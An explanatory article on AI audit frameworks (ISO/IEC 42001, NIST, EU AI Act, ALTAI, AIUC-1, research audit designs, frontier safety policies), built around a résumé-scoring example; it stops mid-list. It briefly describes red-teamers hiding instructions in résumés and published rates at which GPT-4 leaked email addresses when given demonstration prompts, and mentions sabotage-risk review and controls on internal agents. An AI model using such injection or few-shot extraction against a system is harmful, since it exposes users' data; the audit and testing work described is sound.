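# AI audit frameworks: which ethical and safety risks they cover, and how to find and close the gaps

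## What an AI audit is and what a framework for one contains

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, in which a qualified party assesses evidence against stated criteria or claims and reports a conclusion. Buyers, regulators, investors and insurers want audits because they cannot easily see how a company built a system, or how the system treats people across thousands of cases. Auditors examine software that ranks job applicants, medical tools, and the general-purpose models of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. An audit framework is the document or law that specifies an audit's scope, risks, criteria, evidence, auditor and report. Much of what an auditor finds or misses depends on choices made in the framework before the audit begins.

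### The parts of an audit

When an employer uses a vendor's software to score résumés and interviews the highest-scoring applicants, an audit could examine the scoring model, the whole path from application to invitation, or the way the vendor builds and tests its product. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) calls an audit of a system's properties and outputs technology-oriented, and an audit of a provider's governance and quality management process-oriented. The choice affects which problems an auditor is likely to find. Mökander retells a case from O'Neil (2016) in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a data-gathering program had attached to her file an alleged offence by someone with the same name and postcode. An auditor would probably miss such an error by comparing how often the software selects men and women, but might find it by examining how the vendor collects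 its data.

A criterion is a statement specific enough for an auditor to determine whether it is met. "The impact ratio for women is at least 0.8 over last year's applicants" is a criterion, while "The tool is fair" is too vague. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the employer invited 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75 and the tool does not meet the criterion.

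The evidence would include the employer's records of applications and invitations, the vendor's test results and documents, and interviews with staff at both. The auditor draws a conclusion from this evidence, and the audit's assurance is the degree of confidence justified in that conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

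Readers also use an audit to make different decisions. The employer wants to know whether to keep using the software, a city regulator whether to act, and a rejected applicant whether to complain. Deciding who should read which version is one of the harder questions about AI audits. Brundage and colleagues would share full reports with a company's board and executives, and in some cases with regulators, and give outsiders a summarised or redacted version.

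### Evaluations, red teams, risk assessments and certificates

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely, often for any test of a model. A model evaluation is a measurement, such as how accurately the software predicts job performance or whether it gives different scores to two résumés that differ only in the name. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the assessment that auditors run on the model during an audit. The 0.75 above is an evaluation result. It becomes an audit conclusion when a qualified party compares it with the 0.8, describes the evidence and reports that the tool fell short.

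In a red-team exercise, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave. A red team might hide instructions in a résumé to see whether the résumé's score goes up. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) classes this as exploratory evaluation and cites a 2023 exercise at the DefCon hackers' conference in which over 2,200 people found numerous weaknesses in models. Such an exercise can prove that a failure is possible. If the team finds nothing, how much that shows depends on how skilled the team was and how long it tried.

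A risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of audit, the bias audit and the regulatory inspection, from risk assessments done before launch and impact evaluations done after it. The résumé vendor can write a risk assessment itself. An auditor can later check whether the vendor wrote one, whether it left out the case of the applicant whose file had someone else's criminal record, and whether anybody acted on it.

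A certificate records a favourable conclusion and leaves out most of the rest of the audit report. An unfavourable audit produces a report but no certificate, so it is useful to distinguish the two. Certificates can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust their models and the software around them. A vendor that retrains its scoring model in June may still be showing customers a certificate from May.

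Most of the published AI audit work in one recent review falls short of the stricter meaning of audit. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that audit how AI components fit together with each other and with their surroundings. They compared these with aerospace audits, which use independent external auditors, follow a standard or certification scheme, and test evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a claim about a whole aircraft system needs a test of the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the 58 referred to an established standard or certification, and most had no external auditor. Davis and colleagues conclude that the work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. Their searches date from late 2024 and favoured academic databases, and roughly two-thirds of the documents propose a method without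 applying it, so the finding describes a young research literature better than commercial practice.

### Who audits, and what they check

The résumé vendor's own staff can audit the product, the employer can audit the vendor, or an outside firm can do the audit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls these first-party, second-party and third-party audits. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited organisation nor its customers. ISO's draft of its general auditing guidance (2025) concentrated on first-party and second-party audits and left third-party certification to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The guidance is now in its fourth edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026).

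Birhane, Steed and colleagues define an audit in *AI auditing* (2024) as an independent assessment that aims at accountability. They count anyone operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system as independent, so a separate department at the vendor could qualify. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues accept that internal audits are useful but argue that such audits cannot assure the public. They write that it would be farcical for a business to turn away outside accountants because it had already checked its own books.

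An auditor can verify a claim or evaluate against a standard. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the vendor advertises that it tested the software on 50,000 applicants and found no gap between men and women, the auditor asks for the test, reruns it and reports the result. Evaluation against a standard means comparing the product or the company with a requirement, whatever the vendor has claimed. The two can give different results, because the vendor's claim may be true of its 50,000 test applicants while the ratio at this employer, with its own applicants and cut-off score, is 0.75.

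The auditor also has to decide how much to distrust the evidence. If the file of applicants lacks several hundred rejected women, the cause could be an error, such as a faulty export, or deception, such as a vendor employee deleting the rows. Either would make the published ratio wrong, but they take different work to detect. Comparing the file's total with the employer's own count may expose a careless omission. To catch a vendor that wants to mislead, the auditor would have to draw the records from the live system and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues borrow this distinction from financial auditing and rank audits on four levels of assurance, the lower two of which can catch some errors but are less likely to catch fraud. They also warn of an "expectations gap" in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of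 fraud, while auditors promise much less.

### From company accounts to frontier models

Mökander traces modern financial auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give investors accounts that an auditor had checked. Audits of computer systems borrowed from financial auditing the idea of checking an organisation's controls. COBIT, a standard for auditing information technology, goes back at least to the 1990s, according to Manheim and colleagues.

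Social scientists, meanwhile, used "audit" for a kind of field experiment. In a 2004 study that Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying only whether the name sounded white or black. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers later applied this method to software, where it has the practical advantage of not requiring the company's permission. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls such audits adversarial, in contrast to collaborative audits, in which the developer opens its data and documents to the auditors.

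Algorithm auditing became a distinct field around 2020. The earliest document in Davis and colleagues' collection is from 2019, and the number of documents rises every year through 2024. In 2021 New York City enacted Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an AI system in hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year.

Frontier AI developers were the last to be audited. Manheim and colleagues count the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 among the early safety audits. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier auditing, by their own demanding definition, did not yet exist. However, they counted a review by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, among the first audits at their lowest level. METR had reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. By September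 2026, proposals called for evaluators to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers begin hosting evaluators now. The evaluators would examine at least the monitoring, permissions and security controls of AI agents that work within the company, and the alignment of the company's models with human intentions.

### What a framework fixes, and what it covers

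A framework has six parts to settle. For the résumé software they might look like this.

| Part | What it settles | Résumé software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system, organisation and period the auditor examines | The scoring model and the employer's use of it, over the last twelve months |
| Risks | Which harms the auditor looks for | Unequal selection by sex or ethnicity |
| Criteria | What counts as met or not met | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group |
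| Evidence | What the auditor may see and must collect | Application and invitation records from the employer's own system |
| Auditor | Who may do the work, and which ties disqualify them | A firm with no stake in the vendor or the employer |
| Report | What the auditor writes, and who receives it | Ratios, method and limits, published before the next use |

When a framework leaves part of an audit unspecified, circumstances determine it. For example, Wilson and colleagues audited only one product of the hiring platform Pymetrics in 2021 because, according to Davis and colleagues, they could not get the access to go further. The auditors did state what they had left out. For frontier models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocol and scope of external evaluations, or on how to disclose and act on the results.

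The risks row lists harms that a framework mentions, but auditors may not look for all of them. A risk is *named* if the framework mentions it, *required* if a criterion addresses it, and *tested* if auditors gather evidence on it. In the table above, unequal selection by sex is named and required, and it is tested once the auditor computes the ratio.

Recruiters who rely on the scores for years may slowly lose the ability to judge a résumé themselves. Brundage and colleagues name this kind of harm, the gradual loss of skills as people hand analytical tasks to AI. They say they do not oppose auditing it, but they place it outside the design focus of their framework, which concentrates on harms that can be linked directly to a company's action or inaction. The framework has no criterion for this harm, so an auditor who follows it has no reason to collect evidence on the harm.

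Closing that gap would require a criterion such as "recruiters who have used the software for a year sort a set of unscored résumés as accurately as they did at the start". It would also require measuring their accuracy at the start, because nobody can reconstruct that measurement a year later.

An audit may also leave a risk untested even when the framework has a criterion for it. For example, a criterion may require a procedure for rejected applicants to appeal, and an auditor may mark it as met after reading the procedure, without checking how any appeal was handled.

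### Two claims about facts and failure

In arguing for a standing board to write audit standards, Manheim and colleagues make two claims that are relevant to drafting the criteria and the report.

The first is that an audit establishes facts and need not set the requirement. In their example, an auditor finds that a firm's debts exceed its assets. The firm may be insolvent, but nobody would say it had failed its audit, because the audit has shown its financial position. They apply the same reasoning to the dispute over training AI models on copyrighted material. An auditor can establish whether a developer's training data included such material and what the developer did to keep it out, but not whether the practice is lawful or moral. Regulators and the public can use those findings to judge the practice.

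The claim mostly holds without the 0.8 threshold in the résumé example. The auditor still reports 0.75, and a city council or a rejected applicant can use that number. But somebody had to decide that "selected" means invited to interview rather than hired, which groups to compare, and which months to count. With other choices, the same software might score 0.9. An audit therefore needs rules of measurement even if it has no pass mark, and a framework has to supply those rules even where lawmakers have not agreed on a limit. Manheim and colleagues allow for this by separating standards for how to audit from requirements on the audited firm.

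The larger worry is that the vendor publishes its 0.75 result and goes on selling. Brundage and colleagues insist on meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet, and an auditor's findings probably do little without them. The claim still holds, because the requirement to meet such standards can come from a legislature, a customer's contract or an insurer.

The second claim is that an audit that cannot be failed does not do its full job. The insolvent firm did not fail its audit because its books reported its bad position truthfully. A firm that misstated its books has failed even if it corrects every figure the auditor caught, since the auditor has no reason left to trust the others. Manheim and colleagues extend this idea from honesty to safety, which is a bigger step. In their view, a developer that submits an unsafe system has already failed to build a safe one, even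 if it repairs whatever the auditor finds, and the auditor should report the failure as well as the repair.

Suppose the auditor measures a ratio of 0.75 in March, the vendor adjusts the model, the ratio reaches 0.85 in April, and the May report gives only the second figure. The report is accurate, but its readers cannot learn that the vendor's own tests missed the gap, or ask whether the adjustment will hold with a different employer's applicants. Other vendors also learn nothing about what worked. If every vendor may fix problems before reporting, every report will be favourable, and readers cannot use the reports to tell careful vendors from careless ones. Manheim and colleagues conclude that an auditor should expect to see a record of failures that the company caught itself, and should treat an empty record as a warning sign.

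Brundage and colleagues are more lenient. They envisage auditors and companies working together, with a chance to fix problems before publication. They point to penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a company's systems and then help to fix the weaknesses they find. One practical reason for this approach is that a company may decline an audit if it expects every flaw to be made public. At the time of their survey, frontier developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access.

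The two positions are compatible for the résumé software, since the vendor can repair the model before May and the auditor can publish both ratios with their dates. They differ on whether the public should see the March figure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their planned responses to findings and updates on progress, but these would mean little to readers who don't know the findings. Developers and outsiders still disagree about what to make public. Reuters reported in October 2026, in an exclusive cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), that a fight over disclosure lay behind the AI industry's call for independent reviews.

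## Frameworks for organisations and products that use AI

An auditor of the résumé vendor could examine how the company is run or the software itself, and most general frameworks specify which. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers how a company manages its AI work, while the EU AI Act regulates individual systems according to their use. Guides from American, British and European public bodies list questions for organisations to ask themselves. AIUC-1, a newer private standard, applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Unlike New York City's hiring law, which prescribes the impact ratio, all of these let the company or the auditor choose what to calculate.

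### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management-system standard published jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not for particular products. Organisations of any size can apply it, whether they build AI or only use it. Each organisation sets the boundary of its own management system, which may cover only part of the company.

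Inside that boundary, the organisation follows a cycle that ISO also uses for quality and information security. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff identify and assess risks, choose measures against them, and assess how the organisation's AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation then monitors the results, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. The standard requires it to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but lets it set the threshold itself.

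The standard also lists controls, which are measures that reduce or otherwise change a risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 of them under nine objectives. Companies may leave controls out, and they record their choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". This is therefore the first document to ask for when a supplier presents a certificate. A separate, non-binding annex lists sources of risk such as model drift, the loss of accuracy as real-world conditions come to differ from the training data.

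Independent certification bodies carry out the audits, following the rules in ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025). A certifier may not advise its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not do the client's internal audits under any name. It may not outsource the certification work. Each auditor must have worked full-time for at least four years in IT or data protection, and for at least one year with AI. Until the end of 2027, people who have not yet taken part in enough AI audits may qualify to lead audit teams through information-security audits instead.

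ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, which information the client will withhold, and gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier judges that it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. The rule therefore allows an audit in which nobody outside the company has seen the code or the data, provided the certifier considers the remaining information sufficient.

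A company that falls seriously short of the standard gets no certificate until it corrects the problem. Dhiman says a certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, and a certifier can suspend it, withdraw it or narrow its scope. The standard is voluntary, so the penalty for falling short is commercial. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) say interest in certification surged over the previous year. They work for Schellman, the first certifier that the American accreditation board ANAB approved for this standard, so their employer benefits from that interest. Konfirmity, a compliance vendor, lists Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft among the certificate holders.

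The 2023 text is still in force. CEN, a European standards body, approved it without changes in March 2026 and gave national standards organisations until September to adopt it. A European standard creates a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act only for the requirements it covers, and only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. CEN's approval therefore does not make a certificate proof of compliance with the Act.

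### What the certificate leaves open

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot and holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Its staff identify leaks of customers' personal data as a risk. They decide that a leak in more than 1% of trials would be unacceptable, send the chatbot 1,000 plain requests for other people's email addresses, and record no leaks. Management reviews the result. The certifier's auditors check the risk criteria, the assessment, the test record and the minutes of the review, and find that they all conform to the standard.

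The chatbot may behave differently under slightly more pressure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this risk with published figures for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. With personal data in its context and no example in the prompt, the model disclosed an email address in 0% of trials. When the prompt included one demonstration of a model disclosing such an address, the rate rose to 51%, and with three demonstrations it rose to 84%. If the company had built its chatbot on that model, its test would have been accurate and its certificate valid, but anyone who pasted in a single example could have got an address about half the time.

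Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, present the numbers as a stand-in for a live audit. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may resist better. The example holds whatever the exact rates, because the standard requires the company to assess its risks but lets it decide how hard to test.

A good certifier might ask why the staff tried only plain requests, since ISO/IEC 42006 expects audit teams to know about AI risk assessment as well as paperwork. A working management system should also help after the first leak, because the company has to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. So the certificate is some evidence that the company will respond to problems, but much weaker evidence that the product has no problems. ISO/IEC makes the same distinction by requiring every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or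 services. Certifying a product takes a separate scheme, which can reuse the management certificate to avoid duplicate testing.

### The NIST framework and its twelve generative AI risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, with no certificate attached. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

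- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

An organisation pursues these through four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context and the risks that arise in it, "measure" covers assessing those risks, and "manage" covers deciding which to act on and acting. The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome the organisation should reach.

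One of these outcomes is especially useful for finding what an audit missed. NIST's *Measure* requires that risks which "will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented". If the résumé vendor cannot measure whether recruiters are losing their own judgement, it would have to record that. An auditor can check that the list of unmeasured risks exists and compare it with the risks the vendor identified earlier, but a risk the vendor never thought of will be missing from both.

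In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers twelve areas of risk, which an unsigned reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, gives in short form as follows:

- information that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which is confident but false output
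- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a system
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- value chain and component integration, meaning risks that come in with suppliers' data, models or software

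Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions for these areas in the profile. Because the actions are only suggestions, the profile does not require work on any of the twelve risks it lists. An audit "against NIST" therefore covers only the outcomes and actions that the client and the auditor chose, and readers learn little from a report that does not list them.

An organisation that ignores the framework faces consequences only if somebody else imposes them. Dhiman writes that US agencies refer to the framework and that buyers increasingly expect it in procurement. Colorado's original AI law let a company use its adherence to the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

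The framework's contents are also changing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page confirms that a revision is under way, and in April 2026 the agency published a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST makes the same deletions in the generative AI profile, they could narrow its risk areas on information integrity, bias and environmental impacts. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name. Until the new version appears, an auditor should record which version they used.

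### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements for products apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The résumé software falls under employment. Dhiman reports a common criticism that a system's category depends mostly on a list drawn up beforehand, and hardly at all on how likely or severe the harm is in a given setting. Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

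The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the organisations that deploy the system, and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". An auditor cannot judge whether résumé software meets this requirement until someone defines the appropriate level. The Act leaves most of this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

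Before selling the system, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. Article 43 settles who does it. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the developer assesses itself, in three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system complies.
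3. It verifies that the design process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The résumé vendor can do this without an outsider looking at the software, so its CE mark records a first-party judgement. A city that buys the software and wants a third-party judgement will have to ask for it in the contract.

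The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Developers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated, examines the quality system and the documentation. It can demand the training and test data and, if other ways of checking the system have failed, the trained model. AI inside a product that EU law already regulates goes through the procedure for that product, which for many medical devices also involves a notified body.

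A developer can also argue that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document the argument. The résumé vendor could not use this exemption, because it never applies to systems that profile people.

After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, order corrections and take it off the market. Developers who breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. These powers are the main reason for developers to take the self-assessment seriously, so its effect depends on how often the authorities investigate.

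These EU AI Act requirements did not apply to high-risk systems in 2026. Most of the obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until a developer significantly changes their design. A vendor that offers an "AI Act conformity assessment" today is offering a practice assessment, which may still be worth reading if the supporting documents are available.

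### Checklists from public bodies

Several public bodies wrote audit questions before the AI Act existed. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020. The team that develops or uses a system answers the questions itself. The questions fall under seven headings: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

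ALTAI covers ethical matters more broadly than any framework above. One of its questions is whether the system could de-skill the workforce, a harm that Brundage and colleagues leave out of their audit framework. The team can answer yes and describe a training course, or just answer no. It doesn't have to measure anything, and nobody checks the answer. The question prompts teams to discuss the harm, which may be the most a checklist can do when there is no agreed test. ALTAI is still available as a voluntary tool, with no penalty for a poor result.

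The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers an AI and data protection risk toolkit as a spreadsheet. For each stage from design to deployment, it lists risks to people's rights, such as unfair decisions, excessive data collection or token human review. The organisation rates each risk and chooses from practical steps, which the regulator labels as legal requirements or good practice. Using the toolkit is optional, but a company that breaches data-protection law can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The regulator put its AI guidance under review after Parliament amended that law in June 2025, so users should check each step against the current law.

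*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that many organisations use the UK toolkit and ALTAI as rough security guides, although the toolkit was meant to protect rights and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. A company that has completed both may therefore have no defence against someone poisoning its training data.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) for auditors. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it lists questions to ask, procedures the auditor should follow and types of evidence to collect. For example, an auditor would ask whether the training data suit the model's purpose, then examine documents on where the data came from and test their quality. The framework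 sets no numerical limits, but unlike ALTAI, it specifies the work an auditor should do.

GAO's auditors, an agency's inspector general or an outside assessor can use GAO's general AI audit guide, whose 2021 edition is still current. GAO publishes its findings with recommendations but does not pass or fail the agency. The head of the agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about the recommendations. Agencies can decline a recommendation but must do so publicly. Of the frameworks in this group, this one comes closest to the arrangement that Manheim and colleagues favour, in which auditors establish facts and others decide what to do about them.

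### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

An AI agent that can read a customer's file, issue a refund and send an email can do damage that a chatbot cannot, and buyers have wanted something more specific than a management certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, published the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It groups its requirements under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society category includes misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

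Its requirements are narrower than those of ISO/IEC 42001. Control A.6, for example, is "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information, such as the email addresses in the chatbot example). Independent auditors review the company's safeguards, and testers attack the agent. A certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the technical tests every three months to keep it. A company that fails gets no certificate and, if an insurer relies on the standard, will probably be refused cover or charged more. The standard is voluntary and new, and its publisher plans to revise it every quarter.

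Even for a control this specific, the result depends on the tester. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match personal-data leakage exactly to A.6, closely to NIST's data privacy area, and only partly to the AI Act, through its provision on attacks against confidentiality. They distinguish three routes for a leak. A model may disclose data that someone entered during use, recall data from its training, or carry data from one customer's session into another's. They have not yet built a test for the third route, to which an agent serving many businesses at once is especially exposed. A buyer should therefore ask which routes the testers tested and how hard they tried to extract data, because a pass based on plain requests would repeat the chatbot company's mistake.

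Insurance-linked certification involves conflicting incentives. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test strictly, but a company paid for each certificate can earn more by issuing more. Published loss figures would show which incentive is stronger, but few exist because the insurance is so new.

### Two designs from research

Researchers have also proposed audits that combine an examination of a company with tests of its products, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company's discretion. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a five-stage audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. They drew on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance. For the résumé software, the stages would run roughly as follows.

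In *scoping*, the auditors establish what the software is for, compare this with the company's stated principles, and write down whom the software could harm. They might note that a rejected applicant will never learn the reason.

During *mapping*, the auditors identify the people who build the software and the people it affects. They interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists each way a part can fail, with the likely cause and consequence. One entry could be that a file is matched to the wrong person because two people share a name and postcode, so an applicant is rejected for someone else's offence.

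During *artifact collection*, the auditors gather the documents that the developers should have produced. These include a datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from, and a model card, which reports how the model performs for different groups. A missing document counts as a finding because it shows that the team skipped a step.

*Testing* follows the earlier stages, which determine what the auditors test. They would feed in applicants who share names, compute impact ratios and try to trick the scoring model. They then chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.

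In *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the expectations they wrote down during scoping. They draw up a plan to reduce the risks and file the whole record in a design history. Management can then decide whether to launch, delay or abandon the product.

Listing possible failures before testing makes it harder to test only what is easy. Staff can also see code, data and unfinished versions that outsiders rarely see. The weakness of an internal audit is its lack of independence. The auditors work for the people whose product they may recommend stopping, and management can overrule them and need not publish anything. Raji and colleagues accept this and present the internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny. A third-party auditor could later use its records if the company agrees to share them.

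Language models pose a different problem, because one company may train the model while hundreds of others build products on it. To address this, *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three connected audits for independent third parties to carry out.

The *governance audit* examines the lines of responsibility, risk and quality management, and training records of the company that trains the model. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics. The *model audit* tests the trained model before release for performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Because nobody yet knows all the ways customers will use the model, the auditors measure properties that matter in most uses. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product does what its developer intends and complies with the law, and it tracks the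 product's effects on users over time.

Each audit supplies evidence to the others. For example, if the résumé vendor builds its software on another company's language model, the model auditor might find that the model treats names from different ethnic groups differently. The application auditor then knows to check for this difference by computing the impact ratio on real applicants. If the ratio is 0.75, the application auditor can report it to the company that trained the model, and that company's governance auditor can ask why the company's own tests had not led to a fix or a warning.

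The scheme would probably have caught the chatbot's leak in the model audit or the application audit, even if the governance audit had found no problems. However, it is hard to coordinate because the model company and the vendor may hire different auditors, and neither has to share a report with the other. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that auditing has limits, including the lack of reliable ways to measure some important properties. Their design shows where each test belongs but does not provide tests for those properties.

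### The frameworks side by side

The table gives the position in late 2026. It includes the two research designs, which anyone may adopt but no one enforces.

| Framework | What is examined | Risks listed | Who checks | After a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Examples of risk sources; the company identifies its own risks | Independent certifier, under ISO/IEC 42006 | No certificate, or suspension | Voluntary; adopted as a European standard in March 2026 |
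| NIST framework and profile | How an organisation handles AI risk | Seven characteristics; twelve generative AI risk areas | The organisation, or an auditor it hires | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it | Voluntary; under revision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system in its intended use | Safety, health and fundamental rights, through set requirements | The developer in most Annex III areas; a notified body in some other cases | Correction, withdrawal from sale, fines | Binding from December 2027 and August 2028 |
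| ALTAI | A system and the team behind it | Seven headings, including effects on work and society | The team itself | Nothing | Voluntary |
| UK risk toolkit | Use of personal data in AI | Risks to people's data-protection rights | The organisation itself | Nothing under the toolkit; fines under the law behind it | Voluntary; the regulator's AI guidance under review |
| GAO framework | A federal agency's AI system and its management | Governance, data, performance, monitoring | GAO, inspectors general or outside assessors | Public findings; a written reply to Congress | In use since 2021 |
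| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Six groups, from privacy to misuse | Independent auditor and testers | No certificate; possibly no insurance | Voluntary; frequent revisions |
| Raji and colleagues' internal audit | A product before launch | Those the auditors find in scoping and mapping | The company's own auditors | Management decides | Research design |
| Mökander and colleagues' three layers | The model company, the model and the application | Different for each layer | Independent third parties | Left to regulators and buyers | Research design |

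## Rules and commitments for developers of the most capable models

The résumé vendor may have built its software on a language model that another company trained. If that company is a frontier developer, it faces different rules and commitments: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. These all rely on safety policies and controls that the developer designs itself, and none sets a numerical limit like the 0.8 impact ratio. They differ in who checks the developer's work and what happens if it falls short.

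### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its version a preparedness framework. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe what a complete framework would contain. Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. With invented figures, the steps would be:

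1. The company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
2. It works out how such an attack could come about. A novice might use the model to get past a laboratory step that usually defeats novices.
3. It chooses a test that would reveal this ability, and a threshold. It might act once novices who use the model complete the step twice as often as novices who use only a search engine.
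4. It decides how good the safeguards must be above that threshold. Its filters might have to stop 99% of the attempts that skilled testers make to extract the information.
5. If the safeguards fall short, it pauses development or release until they are good enough.

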